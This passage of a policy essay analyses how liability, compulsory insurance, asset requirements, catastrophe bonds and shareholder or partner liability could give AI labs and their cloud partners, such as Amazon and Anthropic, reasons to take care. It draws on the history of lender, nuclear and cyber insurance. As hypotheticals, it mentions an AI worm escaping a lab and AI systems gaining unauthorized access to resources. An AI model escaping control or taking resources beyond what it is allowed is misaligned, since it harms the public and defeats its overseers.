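The closest precedent for holding a cloud partner liable is a dispute over banks that lent to polluters. The 1980 Superfund law made the owners and operators of polluted sites pay for the cleanup. It exempted lenders that held an interest in a site only as security for a loan, provided they didn't participate in managing it. The law didn't specify how much involvement counted as participating.

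Fleet Factors lent money to a cloth-printing company in Georgia, with the plant as security. The company failed, and Fleet arranged an auction of the equipment. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) later found asbestos and hundreds of drums of toxic chemicals at the plant, and sued Fleet for the clean-up costs. In 1990 a federal appeals court allowed the case to go ahead. It said a lender could be liable if it was involved enough in a borrower's finances to be able to influence how the borrower treated hazardous waste, even if it had never used that influence.

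The judges thought that making lenders liable merely for having influence over a borrower would help the environment. They expected lenders to investigate a borrower's waste practices before lending and to insist on decent standards afterwards. Such a lender has nothing to lose by using its influence, whereas one that becomes liable only by participating is safer if it stays uninvolved. Cloud partners face the same difficulty today when deciding whether to join a lab's safety reviews.

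But a lender could also protect itself by having no influence, or by not lending. In a survey by the American Bankers Association soon after the ruling, more than 60% of the small banks that responded said they had turned down loans because of possible environmental liability, and nearly half said they had stopped lending to certain kinds of business. Some had abandoned polluted property they were entitled to seize, which left the pollution with an owner who couldn't pay. The association was lobbying for an exemption at the time, so its members had a reason to emphasise these effects. Many banks also began requiring an environmental inspection before lending against commercial property, which was closer to what the judges had hoped for.

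The broad test didn't last. Another appeals court soon held that a lender had to do some actual management to be liable. The EPA issued a rule protecting lenders in 1992, but a court struck it down two years later because the agency had no authority to make it. Congress settled the matter in 1996 by letting lenders inspect a site, require a clean-up as a condition of a loan and give a struggling borrower financial advice without becoming liable. Lenders lose this protection if they take over the borrower's environmental decisions or its day-to-day management.

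The survey recorded what banks did about loans, but did not measure whether polluted sites became cleaner. Chen and colleagues' study of the 2008 bankruptcy ruling provides better evidence on that. The ruling made loans more expensive, but it also gave creditors a reason to press weak firms to lower their emissions. The two effects probably occur together, since a lender that expects to pay for pollution will both charge for the risk and try to reduce it.

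Liability is more likely to work with a cloud partner than with these banks. A small-town bank had hundreds of borrowers, knew little about chemistry and could refuse to lend to a petrol station without losing much. Amazon employs many people who understand AI, and its stake in Anthropic is too large to give up lightly.

### What the financier can see

Pitchford (1995), in *How Liable Should a Lender Be?*, showed that making a lender liable can cause more accidents. The lender has to recover the expected cost of liability, and it can collect only if the borrower stays in business, so it demands a larger repayment when no accident happens. The borrower then has less to lose from an accident and less reason to be careful, as with the more expensive loan in Che and Spier's taxi example.

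Suppose a small chemical company borrows $100 million. If there is no accident, it brings in $300 million. An accident does $500 million of harm to the neighbours and leaves the company worthless. The owner can cut the risk of an accident from 20% to 10% with effort worth $14 million. Lenders compete, so they charge just enough to break even on average.

If the lender isn't liable and expects the owner to be careful, it asks for about $111 million back. The owner keeps the other $189 million if there is no accident. Being careful raises the chance of keeping that money by ten percentage points. That increase is worth about $19 million to the owner, so the owner makes the effort.

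Now suppose the lender is liable for the whole $500 million and can't see whether the owner is careful. Even if it expected the owner to be careful, it would need about $167 million back. The owner would then keep only $133 million, and care would be worth $13 million, slightly less than it costs. The lender realises the owner will be careless and raises the repayment to $250 million to cover the higher risk. Victims get paid in full, but accidents are now twice as likely.

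A lender that can see what the owner does can write the $14 million of effort into the loan agreement. It may also want a safeguard that costs $30 million and cuts the risk from 10% to 2%. Without lender liability, the safeguard isn't worth buying, because reducing the risk to a $300 million business by 8 percentage points saves only $24 million on average. With liability, it also saves $40 million in expected damages, so the lender and the owner are better off buying it.

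| Lender's position | Repayment if there is no accident | Does the owner take care? | Risk of an accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not liable | $111 million | Yes, by choice | 10% |
| Fully liable, can't observe care | $250 million | No | 20% |
| Fully liable, can observe care | $112 million | Yes, with the extra safeguard, because the loan requires both | 2% |

Boyer and Laffont (1997), in *Environmental Risks and Bank Liability*, likewise found that the right amount of liability depends on what the bank can observe. Full liability works well if the bank can observe everything that matters. If it can't observe the firm's precautions, making the bank liable for only part of the harm is generally better, which Pitchford also favours. In the example, the owner would still find care worthwhile with the lender liable for up to $440 million.

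The danger Pitchford identified also depends on the lender's bargaining power. In a comment on Pitchford's paper, Balkenborg (2001) showed that the result can reverse if the lender has most of that power. A lender that already takes as much as the borrower can pay cannot charge more for liability, so it does better to encourage care.

Higher charges would probably do little to weaken the incentive of today's largest labs to take care. If Amazon faced a 1% chance each year of paying $50 billion for an accident at Anthropic, it would need about $500 million a year to cover the risk. That is less than 5% of what Anthropic has to pay Amazon for computing. Adding it to the bill would hardly change what Anthropic's owners have to lose, though the same charge would have been crippling in early 2023.

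A partner could check whether a lab had run a particular test or isolated a machine from the internet. It is much harder to observe whether a model is safe, and the lab itself may not know. A liable partner might therefore insist on visible precautions, such as longer testing, and neglect research whose value it couldn't judge.

### Do the separately owned labs do worse?

Anthropic and OpenAI got higher grades than labs inside rich companies in the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index of December 2025, the opposite of what one might expect if liability shielding strongly reduced care. The institute, which campaigns for stricter AI regulation, asked a panel of outside experts to grade eight developers on matters such as risk assessment, published safety plans and governance. Anthropic and OpenAI each got a C+, the highest grade awarded. Google DeepMind got a C, and Meta and Alibaba,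 which also develop models in-house, were in the D range.

This is mild evidence against the idea that the shield matters more than anything else. It can't show that the shield has no effect, partly because there are so few companies. Two of the labs have separate owners and three are inside large groups. Even if ownership made no difference, the two with separate owners would take the top two places one time in ten by chance, because there are ten ways to choose two labs out of five.

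The labs also differ in too many other ways to isolate the effect of the shield. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI largely because they wanted to emphasize safety more, and they would presumably have cared about it under any owner. Meta spent years releasing models for anyone to download and modify, which makes some precautions impossible. Alibaba operates under Chinese law. A clean test would compare Anthropic with an otherwise identical lab that Amazon owned outright and whose liabilities it had to pay, but no such lab exists.

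The grades are also an imperfect measure of care. They rely heavily on what companies publish or tell the institute, so a secretive lab may score badly even if it is careful. A lab can also publish an excellent safety plan and ignore it. The grades are a year old, which is a long time in this industry. Still, no company scored above a D for its plans for the most serious task, preventing a loss of control over very advanced AI. That includes Google, which had all its wealth exposed to claims over its own models. This fits Trout's view that much of the problem has other causes.

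### From frequent spills to a rare disaster

Researchers could study pollution because it happens often. Texas recorded violations every month, and Michigan's petrol stations had thousands of leaks. A liability shield could have a large effect on the risk of AI catastrophes that goes undetected for years. Suppose that two shielded labs each have a 2% chance of causing a disaster in any year, and two exposed labs each have a 1% chance. Although the shield doubles the annual risk, there is still about a 55% chance that none of the four labs will cause a disaster in ten years, which would leave researchers with no accidents to compare.

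Michigan's insurers knew which tanks tended to leak, so they could charge the owners according to the risk. Insurers and firms have no comparable records of models escaping from their developers. A partner that became liable for such an accident might have a strong reason to prevent it but little idea which precaution was worth paying for.

The rarity of AI disasters could make the shield's effect either smaller or larger than in the pollution studies. If managers avoid thinking about such disasters, as Ball suspects, liability won't make them more careful. But the gap between the harm and the firm's ability to pay could be far wider than it was for polluters. Akey and Appel cite an average cost of $43 million for a Superfund clean-up, which was enough to ruin many subsidiaries. American regulators also supervised hazardous waste directly throughout the study period, so any effect of the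 ruling came on top of that supervision. Labs face much less direct supervision.

Control is a bigger obstacle to applying the results to cloud companies. The parents in Akey and Appel's data held at least half of the votes in their subsidiaries, so they could choose the directors and refuse to pay for new equipment. SpaceX has the same power over SpaceXAI, so the study is a reasonable guide to what might happen there. Amazon can't cut Anthropic's safety budget, however little it would owe the victims of an accident. Amazon and Google do have the knowledge and bargaining power to demand more care from Anthropic, and the more relevant risk is that they have too little reason to do so. The experience of lenders suggests that liability could give them a reason, if the law doesn't penalise them for monitoring Anthropic.

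## Compulsory insurance and minimum assets

If a lab can't pay for the disasters it might cause, a government could require it to buy insurance or hold more assets before it builds dangerous models. Many drivers already have to buy insurance, and banks have to hold a minimum amount of their own capital. Such a rule for labs would not make their cloud partners liable for the labs' accidents. The aim is to give the labs themselves more reason to be careful and to leave more money for victims.

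In *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, Shavell (2005) found that an insurance mandate is better than an asset requirement if insurers can observe how careful a firm is. If they can't, an asset requirement may be better, because insurance can then make firms less careful.

### A $20 billion policy

A lab with $10 billion at stake would refuse a $100 million safeguard that halves the 1% risk of a $100 billion disaster, because the safeguard would reduce the lab's own expected loss by only $50 million. Suppose the law now requires the lab to buy $20 billion of insurance on top of its own $10 billion.

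An insurer that just wants to break even would charge $200 million for the policy without the safeguard and $100 million with it. The safeguard therefore saves the lab $100 million in premiums as well as $50 million of its own expected loss, so the lab buys it. In effect, the lab now acts as if it had $30 billion to lose. (The exact saving is $148.5 million, because the lab can't lose money it has already spent on premiums.)

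If the insurer can't tell whether the lab has installed the safeguard, it will charge $200 million either way. The safeguard then saves the lab only about $50 million, as before, so the lab won't buy it. Victims of the disaster would share $30 billion instead of $10 billion, but the disaster would be just as likely.

Insurance can even make the lab less careful about smaller accidents. Suppose the lab also runs a 1% risk of a $15 billion accident, and its policy has no deductible. Without insurance, the accident would cost the lab everything it has, so halving the risk would be worth $50 million to it. With insurance, the accident would cost the lab nothing, so halving the risk would save it money only if its premium fell as a result. A mandate can reduce this problem by requiring the lab to pay the first few billion dollars of any claim itself.

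A $20 billion policy is too small to give the lab the right incentives even when the insurer sees everything. Halving the risk is worth $500 million to society but only $150 million to the lab, so the lab would still refuse a safeguard costing $300 million. It would need $90 billion of cover to value the safeguard as society does. That is more than four times what Trout estimates insurers could offer any one company.

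The premium would stop some projects, though, even if the insurer knew only that the lab planned to train a model and nothing about its precautions. Suppose training a model would earn the lab $250 million and carry the same 1% risk. Without insurance, the lab's expected loss from a disaster is $100 million, so it trains the model. The premium adds $200 million, which brings the total to $300 million, and the lab gives up the project.

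### A $25 billion asset requirement

Suppose the law instead requires every lab building such models to own at least $25 billion more than it owes. If the lab raises the missing $15 billion from shareholders, the safeguard reduces its expected loss by $125 million, so the lab buys it. This works without anyone inspecting the lab, which is its main advantage over insurance.

Shavell's model doesn't include this benefit, because he assumes each party's assets are fixed. In his model, an asset requirement keeps poorer parties out and doesn't change how everyone else behaves. He notes that in Pitchford's model, owners respond to the requirement by investing more in the firm, and the firm becomes more careful. The owners of a lab the size of OpenAI might well do the same, but a start-up worth $50 million couldn't raise $25 billion.

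The usual objection to an asset requirement is that it shuts out small labs. Shavell accepts that some excluded parties would have done more good than harm. For that reason, he finds that the best requirement is always lower than the possible harm. A lab with $95 billion at stake is nearly as careful about a $100 billion disaster as one that could pay in full, so banning the lab would prevent little harm and sacrifice whatever good it does.

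An insurance mandate can exclude fewer useful projects than a minimum asset requirement. Suppose no safeguard exists and any model of a certain kind carries a 1% risk of the $100 billion disaster. Some would be worth $500 million and others $1.5 billion. The expected harm from each is $1 billion, so only the $1.5 billion models are worth building. An asset requirement would have to be about $50 billion to discourage the $500 million projects, and it would also exclude every poorer lab with a $1.5 billion project. If labs had to insure fully instead, any lab that could pay the $1 billion premium could go ahead, and only those with $1.5 billion projects would want to. This is Shavell's example with larger numbers. The advantage is partly theoretical, since nobody sells a $100 billion policy.

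Shavell also assumes that care makes accidents less likely. Kim and Koh, in *Minimum Asset and Liability Insurance Requirements on Judgment-Proof Individuals*, looked at care that limits the damage, and found that it could be best to bar people who can't pay from taking part at all. This is relevant to an escaped worm, because a lab that already owes more than it owns has no financial reason to contain the spread.

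| Rule | What the safeguard saves the lab | Does the lab pay $100 million for it? |
|---|---|---|
| No requirement | $50 million | No |
| $20 billion of cover, with a premium that depends on care | About $150 million | Yes |
| $20 billion of cover, with the same premium for every lab | About $50 million | No |
| $25 billion of assets, and shareholders add $15 billion | $125 million | Yes |
| $25 billion of assets, and the lab can't raise the money | Nothing | The lab can't build the model |

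Shavell thinks compulsory insurance and minimum asset requirements make more sense when the victims are strangers to the seller. Customers who know that a product is dangerous will pay less for it, which gives the seller a reason to make it safer. The hospital in the worm case wasn't a customer, so it couldn't give the seller that reason.

### Nuclear power's Price-Anderson Act

American nuclear operators have had to carry liability cover since 1957, when Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act. Congress wanted to ensure that victims of a reactor accident would get compensation. It also wanted private companies to enter the industry, and the prospect of enormous claims was deterring them. The Act therefore requires cover and limits what the industry can owe.

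Each nuclear site must have $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more than that, the owners of all large American reactors share the excess equally, up to $158.026 million per reactor. eCFR's *Financial Protection Requirements and Indemnity Agreements* still listed these amounts in July 2026. The scheme covered 95 reactors in 2025, so the owners could together owe about $15 billion, plus a surcharge of up to 5%. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) puts the total at about $16.3 billion.

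| Part of the cover | Who pays | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Insurance for the site | A pool of private insurers | $500 million |
| Payments after an accident | Owners of all large reactors | About $15.0 billion |
| Surcharge | Owners of all large reactors | About $750 million |
| Anything more | Congress decides whether to provide it | Not fixed |

Owners pay at most $24.714 million per reactor each year for an accident, so collecting the full amount would take more than six years. But after a severe release, the operator must give up most of its legal defences, so victims don't have to prove that it was careless.

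In 1957 the government provided most of the cover, promising $500 million on top of $60 million of private insurance. Congress later added the shared payments, which grew as companies built more reactors. *The Price-Anderson Act* (Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, 2021) reports that the government's promise effectively ended for large reactors in 1982, when the 80th received its licence.

The shared payments do little to reward an individual operator for being careful. If an accident did $10 billion of damage, insurance would pay $500 million and the owners would pay $100 million per reactor. The company whose reactor failed would owe no more per reactor than its most careful competitor. It would also lose the reactor and face a large clean-up at the site, so it has other reasons to avoid an accident. Because the owners share the payments, each also has a reason to worry about how the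 others run their plants.

No American nuclear accident has done more damage to the public than the first layer of insurance could cover. Insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs after Three Mile Island, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. Within a day or two of the accident, the insurers had staff near the plant giving money to families who had left their homes.

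A worse accident could exhaust the fund. The American Nuclear Society's *Position Statement #54* cites estimates that the most severe accidents at an American plant would cause between $6.05 billion and $56.8 billion in damage outside the plant. The 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan cost more than $200 billion. Critics of the Act call the limit a subsidy, since operators don't have to insure against the worst accidents or pay for them. Its supporters think victims are better off with a fund that pays quickly than with the right to sue a bankrupt utility.

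### Reactor suppliers and cloud partners

The Act also protects the companies that design, build and supply reactors. If a faulty valve caused a meltdown, the operator's cover would pay the public's claims even if the valve maker was to blame. The American Nuclear Society, which supports the Act, calls this "omnibus" coverage and says many suppliers would probably have stayed out of the industry without some limit on their liability.

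A similar law for AI would put a cloud partner in the valve maker's position. At present, the worm's victims could sue a careless partner for the $30 billion that the lab couldn't pay, but under the nuclear model the partner would owe them nothing. This would complete the liability shield, at least for catastrophes.

Victims might still prefer it, because if the lab had to carry another $20 billion of insurance, they would get that money without having to prove anything against the partner. Suing the partner for $30 billion would be worth more on average only if their chance of winning exceeded two-thirds.

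Insurance does less to encourage care. In the earlier example, delaying a release for more testing costs a partner with a 15% stake $55 million in lost profits. When the lab has $10 billion to lose, the partner's share of the benefit from the delay is $7.5 million. Adding $20 billion of well-priced insurance raises that share to $22.5 million, because the partner indirectly pays 15% of the premium. This is enough to make the lab want the delay, but the partner's benefit is still less than the $55 million it would lose.

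It is also harder to argue that cloud companies need this protection. Congress was trying to attract suppliers to an industry that barely existed, whereas Amazon, Google and Microsoft have already committed enormous sums to AI without a special limit on their liability.

### Trout's version for AI

*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes a similar system for developers of the most advanced models. It would cover "Critical AI Occurrences", meaning events that cause a catastrophe or easily could have. The developer alone would be liable, whether or not it had been careless, and its total liability would be capped. It would also have to carry insurance.

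Strict liability matters for compulsory insurance because an insurer pays only what its customer owes. If a lab can escape liability by showing that it ran the same tests as its rivals, its insurer has little reason to care whether those tests were any good. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, argue more generally that insurance probably won't work without liability.

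Making only the AI lab liable reduces the number of lawsuits and makes insurers' losses easier to limit. Otherwise, an insurer that covered the lab, the cloud provider and several business customers might have to pay under all of their policies for the same accident.

He defends the cap partly by arguing that a lab's ability to pay already limits what it can lose. A cap well above that amount, combined with compulsory insurance, would increase what the lab has at stake. He doubts that raising the cap far beyond about $200 billion would make labs more careful, and expects it would mainly make them do less. But doing less may be the right response, because society is better off without a project whose expected harm exceeds its benefits, even if the lab would have run it carefully.

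Trout looks to the government to deal with losses that nobody can insure. It could, for example, promise to cover them and charge every developer a compulsory fee based on its risk. In the base case, the lab has $10 billion of its own and $20 billion of insurance, which leaves $70 billion uncovered. A fair fee for that would be $700 million without the safeguard and $350 million with it. Installing the safeguard would therefore save the lab $350 million in fees, on top of the $150 million it already saves. The total of $500 million equals society's saving.

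A risk-based fee could also influence a lab's behaviour where lawsuits can't. Nobody could sue after human extinction, but a government can collect a fee beforehand. By contrast, the nuclear industry's fees for government cover depend on reactor capacity, so an operator can't reduce them by being more careful.

The difficulty is estimating the risk. One proposal is to survey experts, including those at the labs, and encourage honesty with a scoring method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each expert gives an answer and predicts what the others will say. The method rewards answers that are more common than the group predicted. It might still fail if the labs' employees agreed on a low figure beforehand, and it can't supply knowledge that no expert has. If the experts put both risks at a tenth of their true level, installing the safeguard would reduce the fee by $35 million instead of $350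 million.

Under the same proposal, the fees would help pay for safety research. Labs would contribute to the projects they found useful, and public money would top up the contributions by a formula that favours projects with many supporters. Under the standard formula, a project that got $1 million from each of five labs would receive $25 million in total, while one that got $5 million from a single lab would get nothing extra. This would help with the problem that labs can copy one another's safety research instead of paying for their own.

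### Catastrophe bonds

Insurers already pass some of the risk of hurricanes and earthquakes to investors through catastrophe bonds. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) suggests using them for AI risk. Investors would put money into a separate legal entity, which would keep it in safe assets. The lab would pay the investors a high annual return. If a defined catastrophe happened, the entity would use some or all of the money for compensation, and the investors would lose that amount. A regulator could require labs to issue these bonds as a condition of operating.

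The bond has to specify what counts as a catastrophe. If it pays when a court awards damages, the payment should match the lab's liability, but victims may wait years for it. It could instead pay when something measurable happens, such as an AI system gaining unauthorized access to more than a set amount of resources. That would be faster, but the event might turn out to be harmless, or a real disaster might not meet the definition. A bond could also pay when AI-related losses across the industry pass a threshold. This avoids arguments over whose model was responsible, but it gives each lab less reason to prevent its own accidents. The article suggests a combination, in which a technical failure would release the money into a holding account and a court would later confirm who was liable.

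The lab would pay less if an independent rating of its safety improved and more if it worsened, to reward care. No such rating exists yet, although several organisations test models for dangerous abilities. Bond investors would face much the same problem as an insurer that can't see what the lab is doing.

The first bonds would also be small. If five labs each paid $10 million a year, and investors wanted an annual return of 10% to 14%, the bonds would provide $350 million to $500 million of cover, at most 1% of the damage from the $50 billion worm. At the same rates, $20 billion of cover would cost $2 billion to $2.8 billion a year. Anthropic could afford that, but most start-ups couldn't. Investors might also want a higher return on AI bonds than on hurricane bonds, because an AI disaster would probably reduce the value of their technology shares at the same time.

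### Why cyber insurance did little for security

Cyber insurance is the most discouraging precedent. It grew after a 2002 California law required companies to tell people when hackers had stolen their personal information. People began to sue, and companies wanted cover for the legal bills. In 2012, the Department of Homeland Security held a meeting on how to help the market grow. Officials hoped insurers would find out which precautions worked and offer discounts to companies that took them, as fire insurers do for sprinklers.

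This mostly didn't happen, according to Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI*. Insurers relied on long questionnaires, which could show whether a company encrypted its data but not whether it did so properly. Most set premiums by revenue and industry, so a company that spent heavily on security paid about the same as a similar company that didn't. They resemble the insurer in the base case that charges $200 million with or without the safeguard.

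Insurers struggled to improve because companies kept many attacks secret and hackers kept changing their methods. A wave of ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020 surprised them. They also feared that one flaw in Windows or Amazon's cloud could hit thousands of customers at once, so they limited how much cover they sold and excluded some of the worst cases.

Schwarcz and Wolff expect all of this to happen again with AI. There is little data on accidents, the technology changes quickly, and businesses everywhere depend on a few models. Testing whether a model is safe is probably even harder than testing whether a network is secure. They would rather have regulators require audits, safety tests and accident reports now than wait for insurers to solve the problem.

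Their argument is strong against the idea that insurance could replace regulation, but a little weaker against an insurance mandate for a handful of labs. A cyber insurer with thousands of small customers can't afford to send engineers to each one, but an insurer with $20 billion at risk on a single lab could spend millions inspecting it.

Mispricing could still be unfair to the careful labs. *Negative Effects from Mandatory AI Liability Insurance* gives the hypothetical case of an insurer that puts two labs in the same risk class, although only one tests thoroughly and releases its models in stages. If they pay the same premium, the careful lab subsidises the other. According to the memo, some policies also count lawyers' fees towards the limit, which would leave less of the lab's $20 billion for victims.

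### When insurers do make firms safer

Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, replies that insurers can reduce harm when firms had poor incentives before they were insured. An uninsured homeowner has too little reason to fireproof a house, because much of the benefit goes to the neighbours. A company that insures the whole street benefits from every fire it prevents there.

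An insurer that covered all five labs would also have a reason to pay for developing the $300 million containment method that none of them would develop alone, because the method would save the insurer $500 million.

Trout thinks that Schwarcz and Wolff make too much of the missing data. He argues that a lab can let testers attack its model at little cost, whereas nobody can cause a small nuclear meltdown as a test. He also points to the early nuclear insurers, who had almost no accidents to learn from. They estimated that a serious incident would happen about once in every 400 years of operating a reactor, which turned out to be roughly right. A government report at the time gave a figure of once in 20,000 years. With 95 reactors, the insurers' rate means an incident about every four years, and the government's means one about every two centuries.

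This is good evidence that insurers can estimate the overall risk of a new technology, but it doesn't show that they can tell a careful operator from a careless one. The lab's decision about the safeguard depends on whether insurers can make that distinction. Trout would reply that crude premiums still help, because labs that do more dangerous work would pay more. That is true of the $250 million project, which the premium stops even though the insurer knows nothing about safeguards.

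He also thinks cyber insurance has been improving. Insurers now scan customers' systems continuously and require protections such as two-factor authentication. They get some of their information from the big cloud companies. An AI insurer might likewise ask Amazon or Google whether a lab's test environment was sealed off. But a cloud company that also owns shares in the lab and profits from its growth would not be a neutral source.

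Nuclear power is Trout's best example of insurers improving safety. Insurers inspect plants, rate their safety and model possible accidents, and the rate of serious incidents has fallen by more than 90%. But the Nuclear Regulatory Commission was also inspecting plants and tightening its rules, so it's hard to say how much of the improvement was due to insurers.

Insurers can also save money in ways that don't make anyone safer. Trout describes cyber insurers whose lawyers stopped investigators from sharing their findings with the company that had been attacked, in case the findings became evidence of negligence. The company then couldn't learn from the attack. Either strict liability or a legal duty to report accidents would remove much of the reason to do this.

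Trout and his critics agree more than the titles of their papers suggest. Trout doesn't expect an ordinary insurance market to solve the problem, and both sides want labs to disclose more. He prefers a mutual, a non-profit insurer owned by the labs it covers. It would be exposed to the whole industry's losses, and no single lab would control it. If the labs didn't set one up, the government could require catastrophe cover and make insurers provide it jointly.

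Trout would not let a lab satisfy such a mandate with a "pure captive", an insurer that the lab owns and that covers only the lab. Google and Microsoft already have captives. A captive can set money aside for victims, but it is unlikely to refuse cover to its parent if the parent skips a test.

### What insurers sell and what the law requires

In early 2026, several young companies were offering AI insurance or helping other insurers price it, including Armilla AI, Testudo, Vouch and Trout's employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company. Much of their business comes from companies that want to buy an AI product but don't fully trust the start-up selling it. An insurer can make the sale easier by testing the product and agreeing to pay if it fails. These policies could make AI products more reliable in everyday use, but they are not designed to cover a computer worm that causes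 $50 billion in damage.

Older insurers are more cautious. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* cites a 2025 assessment of generative AI against nine criteria the industry uses to decide whether a risk is insurable. AI failed three and was under strain on five more. The biggest problem was that insurers can't see which models their customers use, what they use them for, or whether the promised safety controls exist.

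Lawmakers in California have moved away from liability. In 2024 the governor vetoed SB 1047, which would have made some developers liable for harm caused by their models. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, note that its successor, SB 53, focuses on making labs report their risks and safeguards. SB 53 doesn't require labs to carry insurance, but Trout considers it a step in the right direction because an insurer would at least know which safeguards a lab claims to have.

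## Making cloud partners and other AI firms share the liability

Compulsory insurance and asset requirements put pressure only on the lab. A government could instead make others, such as the lab's cloud partner, shareholders or rivals, pay what a bankrupt lab can't. Or it could make labs pay heavily, while they still have the money, for small accidents that might easily have been disasters. Legal scholars have written little about applying any of these measures to cloud companies. Van der Merwe and colleagues, for example, list cloud providers among the firms that tort law might usefully govern, but leave them for future work.

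### One business, several companies

Adolf Berle, a law professor at Columbia, argued in *The Theory of Enterprise Entity* (1947) that courts should pay more attention to the actual business than to its legal paperwork. The state lets people form a company so that they can run a business through it. If one business is split among several companies, Berle thought, a court could treat them as one and let creditors collect from the whole business.

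The taxi case, *Walkovszky v. Carlton*, shows how far American judges were willing to take this idea. Carlton's ten companies carried the legal minimum of $10,000 of insurance per cab. The injured man alleged that they shared their financing, supplies, repairs, staff and garages. New York's highest court accepted that facts like these could make the larger business liable. But it refused to make Carlton pay personally, because the complaint didn't say that he had been running the business as his own. If the minimum insurance was too low, the judges said, the legislature should raise it. (The man later amended his complaint, and the courts let the new version go ahead.)

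Enterprise liability of this kind fits SpaceX and SpaceXAI fairly well, since they belong to one corporate group, but not Amazon and Anthropic. Some courts won't go even as far as New York's. In 2008 the Texas Supreme Court rejected a similar theory, holding that companies may share names, offices, accounting and employees without becoming liable for one another, as long as they don't abuse the arrangement. A legislature that wanted to reach cloud partners would therefore have to write a new rule.

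Under such a rule, if a judgment against the lab exhausted its money, a cloud partner that counted as part of the lab's business would owe the rest of the judgment. Victims wouldn't have to show that the partner had been careless or had known anything.

In the base case, a lab with $10 billion at stake can pay $100 million for a safeguard that halves a 1% risk of a $100 billion disaster. Under enterprise liability, the partner would owe the $90 billion the lab couldn't pay, so the safeguard would cut the two companies' expected losses by $500 million, as much as it cuts society's. The lab still wouldn't buy the safeguard by itself, because its owners would save only $50 million. The partner would have to pay for it or insist on it, and probably would, because it would save the other $450 million.

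### Which partners would count

One possible test is control, under which a partner is part of the business if it can direct what the lab does. This test is the most familiar to lawyers, and it would cover SpaceX but not Amazon and Google, which have almost no votes in Anthropic. A partner could also avoid liability by giving up board seats and vetoes, which would make it less able to prevent an accident.

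Liability could also depend on revenue share. Microsoft receives 20% of OpenAI's revenue, so it benefits when OpenAI sells more. But shopping centres often charge tenants a percentage of sales, and people don't generally consider the landlord part of the tenant's business. A partner could also avoid liability under this test by switching to a fixed fee of about the same size.

A court could also ask how far the partner has integrated the lab's model into its own business. Microsoft builds Copilot on OpenAI's models, and Amazon sells Claude through Bedrock. This test is harder to avoid, because a partner would have to give up valuable products to do so. However, it could also cover the thousands of ordinary businesses that build products on Claude, and it would miss a company that only financed and hosted a lab.

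A combination would probably work better than any one of these. Suppose the law covered any company that owned at least 10% of a lab and held at least 10% of its purchase commitments. Google and Amazon would qualify as Anthropic's partners, with 13.5% and 12.3% of its $895.4 billion in commitments, but Microsoft, with 5%, would not. Requiring both conditions would exclude companies that only invest in a lab or only supply it.

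Investors can avoid a fixed threshold by selling shares. Amazon, for example, could avoid all liability by selling about a third of its stake, which would bring it just below 10%. A vaguer standard would be harder to avoid, but nobody could be sure in advance who was liable, and investors dislike that uncertainty too.

The rule would also need to cover labs with more than one partner. If Amazon and Google each owed the full unpaid amount, victims could collect from whichever was easier to sue, and the two companies could divide the bill between themselves later. This is better for victims, but it would make Amazon's exposure depend on whether Google could pay, which is a small concern with these two companies.

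### Charging shareholders in proportion

Hansmann and Kraakman would avoid most of these questions by charging every shareholder. If a company can't pay its tort victims, each shareholder would owe a share of the shortfall proportional to its stake in the company. The owner of 25% of the lab would owe 25% of the unpaid $90 billion, or $22.5 billion, however rich or poor the other shareholders were.

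This answers several arguments for limited liability. Easterbrook and Fischel worried that under unlimited liability, investors would have to monitor one another's wealth, and shares would be worth less to the rich. Neither problem arises if no investor has to cover another's share of the debt. The sums would also be bearable for small investors. Someone with $1,000 of Anthropic shares, valued at the price when the company went public, would owe about $667 if it left $1 trillion unpaid.

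If every shareholder could pay, the rule would put the full $100 billion at stake in the base case, and the safeguard would save the owners $500 million, as much as under enterprise liability. The managers who decide on the safeguard work for those owners.

A government might prefer to charge only the large cloud partner, and not pension funds or employees. With a 25% partner, that adds $22.5 billion to the lab's $10 billion. The safeguard then saves the lab and its partner a combined $162.5 million, which is more than it costs. The lab's own saving is still $50 million, so whether it adopts the safeguard depends on the partner's ability to influence it. The partner saves $112.5 million in expected liability and another $12.5 million through its shares, so it would gain even if it paid for the whole safeguard.

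The rule has to set a date for deciding which shareholders are liable. If it held liable whoever owned shares when victims sued, Amazon could avoid liability by selling as soon as it heard about the worm. Hansmann and Kraakman would set the date earlier if the company's managers knew before then that claims were likely. In the worm case, that might be the day the lab's staff saw it leaving the lab.

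Critics of unlimited shareholder liability doubted that victims could collect from shareholders. In *Unlimited Shareholder Liability Through a Procedural Lens* (1992), the law professor Janet Cooper Alexander pointed out that a state court often has no power over shareholders who live elsewhere and have done nothing in the state. Joseph Grundfest, in *The Limited Future of Unlimited Liability* (1992), expected the shares to end up with investors whom victims couldn't reach, while everyone else bought financial contracts that tracked the shares' value. Both objections are much weaker for a rule aimed at cloud partners. A court can easily reach Amazon, and few investors able to buy its $220 billion stake would be too poor or too remote to sue.

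A less strict version would copy the double liability that American bank shareholders once faced. A partner that owned a quarter of a $10 billion lab might owe another $2.5 billion. The safeguard would then save the lab and the partner only $62.5 million, so they still wouldn't buy it.

### Making rivals pay the rest

Under Friedman's proposal for shared residual liability, if one of the most advanced AI firms caused a catastrophe that it couldn't fully pay for, all the others would have to cover the remainder. He borrows the idea from state associations that charge other insurers to pay an insolvent insurer's customers.

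Each firm's share of the bill would depend on how risky it was. A formula would estimate this from the computing power it uses, the size of its models and its revenue from AI products. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures American bank deposits, calculates banks' fees in a similar way. If the formula measured safety, a safer firm would owe less when a rival failed. But with these inputs, a firm that used the same computing power as its rivals and tested its models twice as thoroughly would get no discount for the extra testing.

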